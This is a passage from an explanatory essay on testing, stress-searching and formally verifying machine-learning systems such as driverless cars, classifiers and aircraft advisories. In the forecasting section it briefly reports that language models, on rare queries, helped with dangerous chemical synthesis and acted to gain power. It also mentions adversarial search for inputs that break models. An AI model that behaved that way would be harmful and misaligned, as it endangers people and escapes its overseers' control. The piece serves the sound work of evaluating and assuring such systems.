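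The November incidents also suggest that engineers may not always be able to deal with a danger once they know about it. Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones since April, had a very large simulator, and changed both its software and its procedures, yet the failure recurred. The changes may still have helped. Thirteen cars entered closed areas on three days in April and May, and three did so on 5 November, but nobody outside the company can work out whether the failure rate fell without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly in each period.

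The incidents also came in clusters, involving five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Such clusters would be expected when every car in a fleet tends to fail in the same situations.

How much weight a regulator should give such failures depends partly on values. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in July that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". The average is the right measure for the total number of injuries, and on city streets it strongly favours Waymo, but the safety of a road worker behind a line of cones depends on how the cars behave at that line. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction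 zones and emergency vehicles, which Waymo cannot do by adding more uneventful miles on city streets.

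## Tests chosen to expose failures

Engineers can test how a car handles construction zones by laying out cones on a test track or generating lane closures in a simulator, without waiting for the car to encounter them on the road. Almost all randomly sampled tests cover situations that a system handles easily, and choosing the tests avoids that waste. But the zero-failure rule holds only when tests are drawn at random from the conditions of use. Engineers who choose tests another way need a different reason to draw conclusions about the situations they left out.

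### Covering every small combination

A *covering array* is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, testers call the method pairwise testing. Three yes-or-no factors allow eight combinations, but these four tests contain every pair of values:

| Test | Rain | Darkness | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
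| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Test 4 would expose a car that fails whenever it rains in the dark, but no test would expose one that fails only when all three conditions occur together, because no row has "yes" in all three columns.

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. In a standard example, 13 factors with three values each allow 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. There are 78 pairs of factors with nine settings each, or 702 pairs of values, and each test covers 78 of them. Nine tests would cover them all if no pair of values appeared twice, but that is impossible with more than four factors. The minimum for 13 factors is 15 tests, as it is for any number of three-valued factors from 11 to 20, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019).

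Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests. Kokkala and colleagues quote a formula by which ten tests are enough for up to 126 yes-or-no factors. If an outline has 100 patches, each visible or hidden, ten images can show every pair of patches in all four combinations.

Extra values and larger groups of factors cost much more. Any t factors with v values each have vᵗ settings, and one test can contain only one of them, so a covering array needs at least vᵗ tests:

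| Factors covered jointly | 3 values each | 10 values each | 1,000 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 1 million |
| 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 4 | 81 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| 6 | 729 | 1 million | 10¹⁸ |

With 1,000 values per parameter in Yuille and Liu's rendering program, testers could cover all pairs of values but not all groups of six. To cover those groups, they would have to use coarser values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first divide any continuous factor, such as brightness, into a finite set of values.

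The comparison between 15 tests and 1.6 million also exaggerates the gain over random testing. If testers chose all 13 values at random each time, 15 tests would contain about 83% of the pairs, and about 80 tests would probably contain them all. The gain over tests drawn from ordinary traffic is much larger, because a pair such as snow and a child in the road might not appear in millions of miles.

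A system that passes every test in the array has no faults if two conditions hold. The listed factors must fully determine whether the system fails, and any fault must come from a combination of at most t values that causes failure whatever the other factors are. The array tests every such combination, so any fault would make at least one test fail. This reasoning does not depend on how often any combination occurs on the road, but testers seldom know how large t has to be.

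### How many factors a failure needs

The US standards institute, NIST, has tried to measure how many factors must combine to cause a failure in conventional software. According to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. One of its examples is a fault that appears only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2.

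Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) compared faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and found that most failures in each depended on only a few factors. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, about 40% of the web server's failures needed only one value, such as an overlong file name, another 30% needed two, and almost 90% needed three or fewer. No recorded failure needed seven factors. NIST therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason".

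In a summary of six studies, NIST's Rick Kuhn put the largest number of factors involved in a failure at between four and six, but called the data "certainly not conclusive". The data may also be biased towards simple faults, because engineers are less likely to encounter and diagnose a failure that requires seven conditions to coincide. In several studies cited by NIST, four-way to six-way tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but exhaustive testing is possible only for programs with few inputs.

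### Whether the rule holds for neural networks

The rule makes sense for software written by hand, because programmers write conditions such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is low" and seldom join seven of them together. Programmers don't write the conditions in a deep network, and every pixel may affect its answer. Yuille and Liu show a photograph of a king penguin that a network labels a chihuahua after a change too faint for people to notice. If each pixel counts as a factor, such a failure can depend on thousands of factors.

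Testers therefore use broader factors, such as weather and lighting, and hope that each failure depends on only a few of them. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* extends the rule to driverless cars and recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations. Its example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. It also quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which three-way tests of driving systems found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random and search-based tests did not always do so. NIST has counts of how many factors combine to cause software failures, but it offers none for neural networks, and it calls testing systems that include them an unsolved problem.

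In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) provide indirect evidence that small groups of factors explain much of a network's average behaviour. They changed images or sentences in several ways at once, such as by blurring, brightening and enlarging a picture, and measured the share of inputs that a network still classified correctly. If the changes act independently, a network that still classifies 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs correctly under three separate changes should classify 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% correctly under all three together.

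Real changes may interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the results for single changes and pairs. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, there are 90 such tests, and the model predicts the other 125, which combine all three. In five image and language tasks, its predictions for groups of three and four changes had an overall error of less than 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. Pairs are a good guide to the average effect of larger groups. But an error of several percentage points is far too large to rule out a rare failure that occurs only in a larger group.

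Wan and Wang (2026) ran a stricter check in *M3-Test*. They tested every combination in their set, so they could count what any shorter list of tests would miss. They asked four fairly small models, with up to eight billion weights, 1,500 questions about photographs. For each test, they degraded the photograph in one of five ways and misspelled or reformatted the question in one of five ways, each at one of four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question.

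Two of the models, from the Qwen family, answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly both in their original form and after each change applied alone. More than a quarter of those questions were answered incorrectly under at least one combination of changes, even though fewer than 0.6% of the trials with combined changes failed. In one case, the model still answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred or when a few letters in the question were garbled, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% of them recurred, so chance variation explains few of them.

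They then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question:

| Order of testing | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Conditions that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays had four factors, the type and strength of each change. They did better than random testing, but even the best of 64 arrays did worse than starting with the strongest changes. That approach was not reliable either, since 14% and 11% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum strengths failed under a milder combination.

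Part of the reason is that a factor value such as "typing errors, strength three" stands for many different misspellings. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a milder setting might damage a more important word. Unlike an altitude of zero, which is the same input in every test, "a rainy night" covers many inputs, and a network may cope with one and fail on another. This breaks the condition that the listed factors determine the result, so passing one test of a pair shows only that the network handled one example of it.

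The most effective testing order used results from three other models on different photographs. It worked because networks share many weaknesses, but collecting those results took hundreds of thousands of runs, so this approach is practical mainly for developers who have already tested earlier models. Each condition combined only one change to the picture with one to the question, so the experiment cannot show whether failures ever require seven factors, and NIST's rule remains unconfirmed for learned systems.

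### Counting neurons instead of situations

For a time, researchers hoped to avoid listing factors by measuring activity inside the network. Software testers routinely measure which lines of a program their tests have run, but this is uninformative for a network because nearly every input runs the same lines. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues instead proposed measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The 10,000 standard MNIST test images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three classifiers of handwritten digits, which seemed to leave room for more thorough tests.

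Later researchers proposed many refinements. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one called DeepCT, which applies covering arrays to combinations of neurons and requires a lot of computation in large networks. However, activating a neuron is not enough to test what it does, because it may respond correctly to one input and wrongly to the next, and many neurons may have to act together to produce an error.

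In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs containing harmless noise, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Using coverage to guide test generation raised the yield of misleading inputs by less than 5%. The measures usually rose with the variety of a test set, which is useful but much easier to achieve than finding faults. Wan and Wang cite earlier work in which higher neuron coverage was not associated with finding more defects, and NIST also doubts that neuron coverage has much to do with safety.

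### Searching for the worst case

Covering arrays and neuron coverage are both meant to make testing broad. Yuille and Liu instead wanted testers to concentrate on weak points, as engineers do with aircraft. They likened the usual way of testing to decision theory, in which nature supplies the inputs and the tester averages the losses. They preferred game theory, in which an opponent chooses the inputs that do the most damage. If a system performs well on the worst input the opponent can choose, it performs at least as well on every other input available to that opponent.

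Failures are easiest to expose when testers already know the few factors that cause them, because they can vary just those factors. For programs that judge distance from two cameras, these include shiny or textureless surfaces. Yuille and Liu thought that nobody could list such factors for most tasks. They proposed extending adversarial attacks, which usually make tiny changes to one image, to larger changes such as hiding part of an object or altering its material, as long as people would still recognise the object.

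Shu and colleagues turned this into a working method, the *adversarial examiner*. It measures

E = average over objects z of [ max over conditions s of L( f(g(z, s)), y(z) ) ]

Here z is a three-dimensional object, s is a complete set of viewing conditions, and g is a graphics program that draws the object under those conditions. The network f classifies the image, y(z) is the right answer, and L is the loss. An ordinary test averages the loss over objects and conditions, whereas the examiner finds the condition with the highest loss for each object and then averages those losses over objects.

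The scene had 12 factors. Four described the sun (three angles for its direction, and its strength), four described a lamp (its strength, its distance and two angles of position), and four described the camera (its distance, two angles of position and its tilt). Shu and colleagues chose the sun's direction at random for each object and kept it fixed, so the search covered the other nine factors.

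They tried two search methods:

- *Reinforcement learning.* A small network picks a value for each factor in turn from 100 options and receives a reward when the classifier loses confidence in the right answer. It gradually becomes more likely to pick damaging values.
- *Bayesian optimisation.* A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the loss at every untried setting, together with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next test is the setting where the loss might plausibly be highest, so the search is drawn both to known weaknesses and to unexplored conditions.

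The targets were two image classifiers, AlexNet and the newer ResNet34, which had trained on ten randomly lit and angled images of each object in a collection with 55 categories. For each category, Shu and colleagues chose the held-out object that the classifier recognised most confidently. The table gives the average probability that the classifiers assigned to the right category:

| Classifier | Search method | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
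|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |

Networks that did moderately well on random views therefore did very poorly on the worst ones, even for the objects they recognized best. The examiner also found weaknesses that Shu and colleagues had deliberately introduced. When they left views from far above and far below out of the training images, the failures it found clustered in those two regions.

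More varied training data reduced the problem. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, ResNet34's confidence was 64% if it had trained on ten images of each object, but only 19% if it had trained on one. This agrees with the experiments on new combinations.

The main objection is that the worst case may be unfair or irrelevant. Shu and colleagues required that people still be able to name the object, but they also reported that bowls and barrels were easy targets because both look like plain round shapes from underneath, and a person might confuse them too. The score also gives the worst view the same weight whether a camera would record it every day or never. Someone testing a driving system would have to limit how strange a scene may be, which again requires deciding which situations matter.

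Later tools search over more kinds of change. Wan and Wang describe VLTest, which alters both a picture and a question, checks that the correct answer hasn't changed, and compares four matched inputs to identify which change caused a failure. MoST searches over the strength of each change when a model has to locate an object. Developers of language models similarly use one model to search for prompts that make another misbehave.

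### Why an unsuccessful search is not proof

One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, but finding no failure proves much less. The reinforcement-learning search had found no weakness in either classifier after 100 steps, yet by step 500 confidence had fallen to 2% and 13%. Testers who stopped at step 100 could have reported that both classifiers were as good under attack as on random views. Testers who used only Bayesian optimisation would have put ResNet34's worst-case confidence at 46%, more than three times the figure found by reinforcement learning. A search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a better search may raise it.

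The zero-failure rule also does not apply, because a search does not choose its tests at random. If each of nine factors has 100 options, there are 10¹⁸ possible combinations, and any search can try only a negligible share of them.

Searches succeed because they can follow gradual changes in the network's output. If confidence falls a little as the light gets brighter, the search tries still brighter light. But suppose that a network fails only when the lamp, the camera and the tilt each take one particular value out of 100. Results for other settings would not lead the search towards those values, so each try would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the failure. Deep networks had the same difficulty in learning hierarchies where no group of features helped to predict the label on its own. To rule out failures over a range of conditions, engineers need a mathematical proof about the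 network instead of a search.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Regulators often need to know how frequently a system fails as well as whether it can. *Importance sampling* answers this by generating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then giving each failure less weight. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

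p ≈ (1/n) × [ fail(x₁) × P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + fail(xₙ) × P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ) ]

where fail(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. A situation that the test makes 1,000 times too common counts for one-thousandth as much. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that Q gives some chance to every situation in which the system can fail.

Suppose that a child runs into the road on one trip in 100,000, that a car hits the child one time in ten, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. To estimate it to within 20%, testers need about 96 crashes, which would take 96 million random trips. If they instead put a child in half of their simulated trips, each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 2,000 trips they can expect 1,000 children and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

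100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The precision is about the same, with 48,000 times fewer trips.

The method fails if the testers have overlooked a danger. Suppose the car also crashes into every fallen mattress, and one trip in 100,000 involves a mattress. The true crash rate is then 11 in a million. Half of the test trips now involve a child, which makes mattresses half as common as on real roads. A run of 2,000 trips therefore has about a 1% chance of including one. The other 99% of runs would give an estimate around one in a million, which is 11 times too low, with a reassuringly narrow margin of error. In a run that did include a mattress, that single crash would have a weight of 2 and push the estimate to about one in 1,000, roughly 90 times too high.

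Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the method to driving in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, when it was most likely to expose a weakness. The weights then corrected for the extra danger. A real automated car drove on highway and urban test tracks while software added this virtual traffic to its surroundings. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have.

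RAND calculated that measuring a death rate as low as that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A gain of 1,000 to 100,000 times would reduce that to between 8.8 million and 88,000 miles, which a company could cover before releasing a car.

However, the result depends on P, the model of how often real drivers do dangerous things. If cars cut in at a certain distance twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be half the true rate, however many tests the engineers run. Engineers must estimate these frequencies from ordinary driving records, which contain few of the most dangerous manoeuvres. Like any simulation, the model also omits dangers nobody has put into it, such as an unusual object on the road.

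### The curse of rarity

Engineers can choose a good Q only if they have some idea where the failures are, and a program that learns Q from data has to encounter failures before it can make them more common. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two members of the same research team, call the underlying problem the *curse of rarity* in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They write that safety-critical events are so rare among the many possible combinations of conditions that most data contain almost no information about them.

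The curse affects training as well as testing. If an event occurs in one example in a million and each training batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 out of 1,000 batches don't contain the event, so the network learns nothing about the event from them. A batch that does contain it changes the weights in a way that depends heavily on the details of a single case. Adding more ordinary data does not change this ratio.

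Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by removing uneventful moments from the training record and joining the critical ones together, so that nearly every remaining example was informative. This works if engineers can recognise a critical moment. They can use distances and speeds to judge how close two cars came to colliding, but there is no similarly simple measure for detecting when a network is about to misclassify a child as a shadow.

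### Predicting the worst of a million from the worst of a thousand

Testers who can measure how close each input comes to causing a failure may be able to forecast failures they have never seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may behave well in a test of a few thousand queries but give someone dangerous instructions once it answers billions.

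Because a language model generates words partly at random, the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can calculate the probability of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words. For a broader kind of behaviour, they can estimate it by running the same query many times. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million will almost certainly pass an ordinary pass-or-fail test, but measuring the probability reveals the remaining risk.

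The forecast uses only the queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall linearly as the score rises. Testers can fit a line to the highest-scoring queries in their sample and extend it.

In practice, if they write the highest probability as 10⁻ᵏ, the exponent k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, and further falls of a quarter give this forecast:

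| Number of different queries | Highest chance of the behaviour on any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would therefore probably appear if users repeated the worst of a million queries a few hundred times. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when undesirable behaviours would emerge in sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the test sample. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and acting to gain power.

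This method learns much more from a test with no failures than the zero-failure rule does, because it uses near misses that a count of failures would discard. But it assumes that the pattern among the worst queries in the sample continues far beyond them, and that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did. Extrapolating by a factor of 1,000 extends a test of 1,000 queries to a million, while a popular model answers billions, some from people trying to make it misbehave. If a model gives harmful answers only when a query contains a certain unusual phrase, and no query in the sample contains it, the measured probabilities will not reflect the danger and the forecast will be too low.

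## Proofs, operating limits and run-time checks

Any sample or search can miss a failure that depends on one rare trigger. A mathematical proof can rule it out because it covers every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many. *Formal verification* of a network means searching for such a proof by computer. The user supplies the network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A program called a verifier then proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

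### A proof about two neurons

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method with a network of two hidden neurons. A slight variation on it has one input, x, and these steps:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Engineers call this function a ReLU, and many modern networks use it. Suppose that x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the user wants a proof that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier can start with *interval bounds*, which track the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

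1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since −x also lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. They allow a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which cannot happen, because a is positive only when x is positive and b only when x is negative. The verifier therefore splits the region in two. If x is zero or more, b is zero, and if x is zero or less, a is zero. In both cases the output lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

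Larger networks need more splitting. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. This is the same exponential growth that occurs with combinations of factors. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, the bounds often show that a neuron stays on or off throughout the region, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the neurons.

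### The collision-avoidance networks

They tested the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests don't check the situations that fall between the simulated ones.

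Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. They proved, for example, that none of 42 networks would output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property, concerning a distant, much slower aircraft, for 41 networks in a total of four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. The method also found an input on which one network's advice contradicted the original table, confirming a discrepancy that engineers had noticed in simulations.

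One of the properties was itself mistaken. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Even for networks with only five inputs, experts had trouble stating exactly what they wanted. The proofs also cover only the advice. They don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move and whether the sensors are right.

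### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of under two minutes for each. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The runner-up was a verifier that its developers had built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A selection of the winner's results shows what makes a problem hard:

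| Task | Inputs | Weights in the network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
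| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was among the easier ones, partly because some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The winner failed to solve 77 cases involving the vision transformers, which contain more complicated functions than ReLU, even though their designers had shrunk them to about 70,000 weights. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, but the winner found violations in 36 of 45 cases. Large networks are still difficult in general, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers struggle with more than a few million neurons.

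Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one such network in the competition report classified 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. When the permitted changes were four times larger, a network trained to resist them classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The best ordinary networks classify more than 99% of these photographs correctly, but without any proof that small changes would not alter their answers.

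A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produces it. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. The winner made one error, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden violations to catch faulty verifiers. Computers also round numbers, so a network's real output can differ slightly from the result of the exact arithmetic in a proof. Ladner and colleagues list it as a long-term goal for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

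### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The more basic obstacle is that a verifier needs an exact statement of the property. The rule "If the other aircraft is closer than this distance and straight ahead, do not report that the way is clear" can be stated exactly because it refers only to quantities the network receives. But nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so "If there is a pedestrian in the image, report one" is not exact enough to verify. If engineers had such a definition, they could use it as the detector. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes full specifications for such tasks as often impractical, if not impossible.

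Researchers therefore start from a photograph that a person has labelled and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. This property, called *local robustness*, can be stated without defining a pedestrian. Most image problems in the competition are of this kind. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a proof that allows each of the 3,072 brightness values to rise or fall by one step out of 255 covers 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different images. That is far more than any test could cover, and far more than the 10³⁹ renderings in Yuille and Liu's example, but the images all look the same to a person.

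The regions can be very small, as in the problems with a moving camera. These were designed to test whether a network would still recognise an object if a robot's camera moved, which matters in practice, but they cover only movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A proof for the view from the other side of the room would need a long chain of such regions.

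*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation (2024)*, which describes one attempt to use these methods, concludes that the proofs give no real guarantee for unseen data, because engineers can usually verify a network only around inputs they already have. Local robustness removes one weakness that Yuille and Liu described, in which tiny changes to an image make a network mistake a penguin for a chihuahua, but it does almost nothing about the combinatorial explosion.

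Attaching an image generator to the network partly solves the problem. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers trained a generator to draw the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two that represent other changes in the scene. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. It can then prove statements about positions and headings, which people can specify, and the winner solved all 60 problems of this kind. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the same idea to a driving network, with properties such as always turning right when the image shows a right turn.

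These proofs cover every image the generator can produce, which may be much more useful than covering near-copies of one photograph. But the generator learned from a finite dataset. If its training images contained no fallen branches on the taxiway, no values of the four numbers will produce one, and the proof does not apply when a real branch appears. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to define correct behaviour depend on the set of inputs a network will receive in use, and nobody has an exact description of that set for a city street.

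### Restricting where a system works

Engineers can set *operating limits* instead of proving more about a system. These are the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system is allowed to work. The industry calls them the operational design domain. A shuttle that runs at 15 mph on one private road in daylight does not need training data on motorways, snow or night driving.

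Operating limits reduce the number of combinations but, more importantly, they reduce the amount of data needed. In Yuille and Liu's rendering program, interactions among up to three of the 13 parameters leave about 285 billion unknowns, too many to estimate from a billion images. If engineers fixed five parameters and allowed only 100 values for each of the other eight, there would still be 10¹⁶ possible images, too many to collect. But there would be only about 55 million unknowns, and a billion images would be plenty to estimate them.

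The method works best for factors an operator controls or can check in advance. A company can keep its cars off freeways, as Waymo now does, and a dispatcher can cancel trips when snow is forecast. But an operator can't keep a child, an escaped horse or a mattress off a public street by declaring it outside the limits. A car may also leave its limits during a trip, for example when fog forms. It must then recognise the change and reach a safe place while driving in conditions it may have little data on.

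Narrow operating limits also make a system less useful, so companies have a strong reason to widen them. Each extension brings back factors that the earlier evidence did not cover, even as the company points to a good record inside the old limits.

### Medicine as a test of narrow limits

Yuille and Liu expected deep networks to succeed in medical imaging because anatomy varies so little, which makes the field a good place to test whether narrow limits are enough. Results on pancreatic cancer support them. In 2023 Kai Cao and colleagues, including Alan Yuille, reported in *Nature Medicine* on a network that looks for tumours and other lesions of the pancreas in CT scans taken without a contrast dye. Radiologists find these lesions hard to see without the dye. The researchers trained the network on 3,208 patients at a single centre and tested it on 6,239 patients at ten centres. They measured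 its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.986 and 0.996.

A few thousand patients were therefore enough to train a network that worked well in other hospitals. In a further test on 20,530 consecutive patients, it detected 92.9% of lesions and raised false alarms for about 0.1% of patients without one. This is impressive for a cancer that doctors usually find too late. But the network still missed about one lesion in 14, so it does not meet Yuille and Liu's demand that a diagnostic program should not overlook a tumour.

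In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. The researchers also found that a network could tell which of the two original systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

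Anatomy varies little, but X-rays also depend on the machine, how staff position the patient and mark the image, and which patients a hospital chooses to scan. Operating limits for a medical network have to include these factors. Hospitals can usually enforce such limits because they know which machine took an image, but someone first has to realise that the machine matters.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

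When nobody can list the relevant factors in advance, engineers can add a program that checks for unfamiliar inputs while the system runs. If an input looks too different from the training data, the system can slow down, stop or refer the decision to a person.

A simple detector for unfamiliar images uses the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. If the network's top answer is "cat" with a probability of only 40%, the image may be unlike those it was trained on. In 2017 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using images from a different collection as the unfamiliar ones. When they set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. Their improved detector, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it, reduced this to 4.3%.

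Even that would be too many errors for a car. Rejecting 5% of familiar images means 90 false alarms a minute from a camera that records 30 images a second. Combining several images would remove some of them, but errors on successive images tend to coincide. If one image in a million shows something unfamiliar, the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms for each real one.

Detection is also much harder when the unfamiliar input resembles the training data. In 2023 the OpenOOD project compared many detectors on networks trained on ImageNet. One leading method had an AUC of about 0.96 on images that looked very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures, but about 0.78 on images of new categories similar to the known ones. A detector is therefore more likely to flag images from a camera covered in mud than images of an unusual kind of vehicle.

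Such a detector faces a version of the same combinatorial explosion as the network it monitors. Almost every street scene is a new combination of familiar parts. A detector that flags every new combination will raise the alarm constantly, and one that flags only new parts will accept a baby in the road if its training data included babies and roads separately. To flag only the dangerous combinations, it would have to learn which factors interact, which the driving network may itself have failed to learn. Detectors are most useful for changes that affect the whole input, such as a broken sensor or an X-ray from an untested machine.

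### A second system with a veto

Another kind of run-time check examines what the system is about to do. Waymo describes a separate "validation layer" on board its cars that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that would violate these or risk a collision.

Checking a plan can be far simpler than making one. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs

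20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

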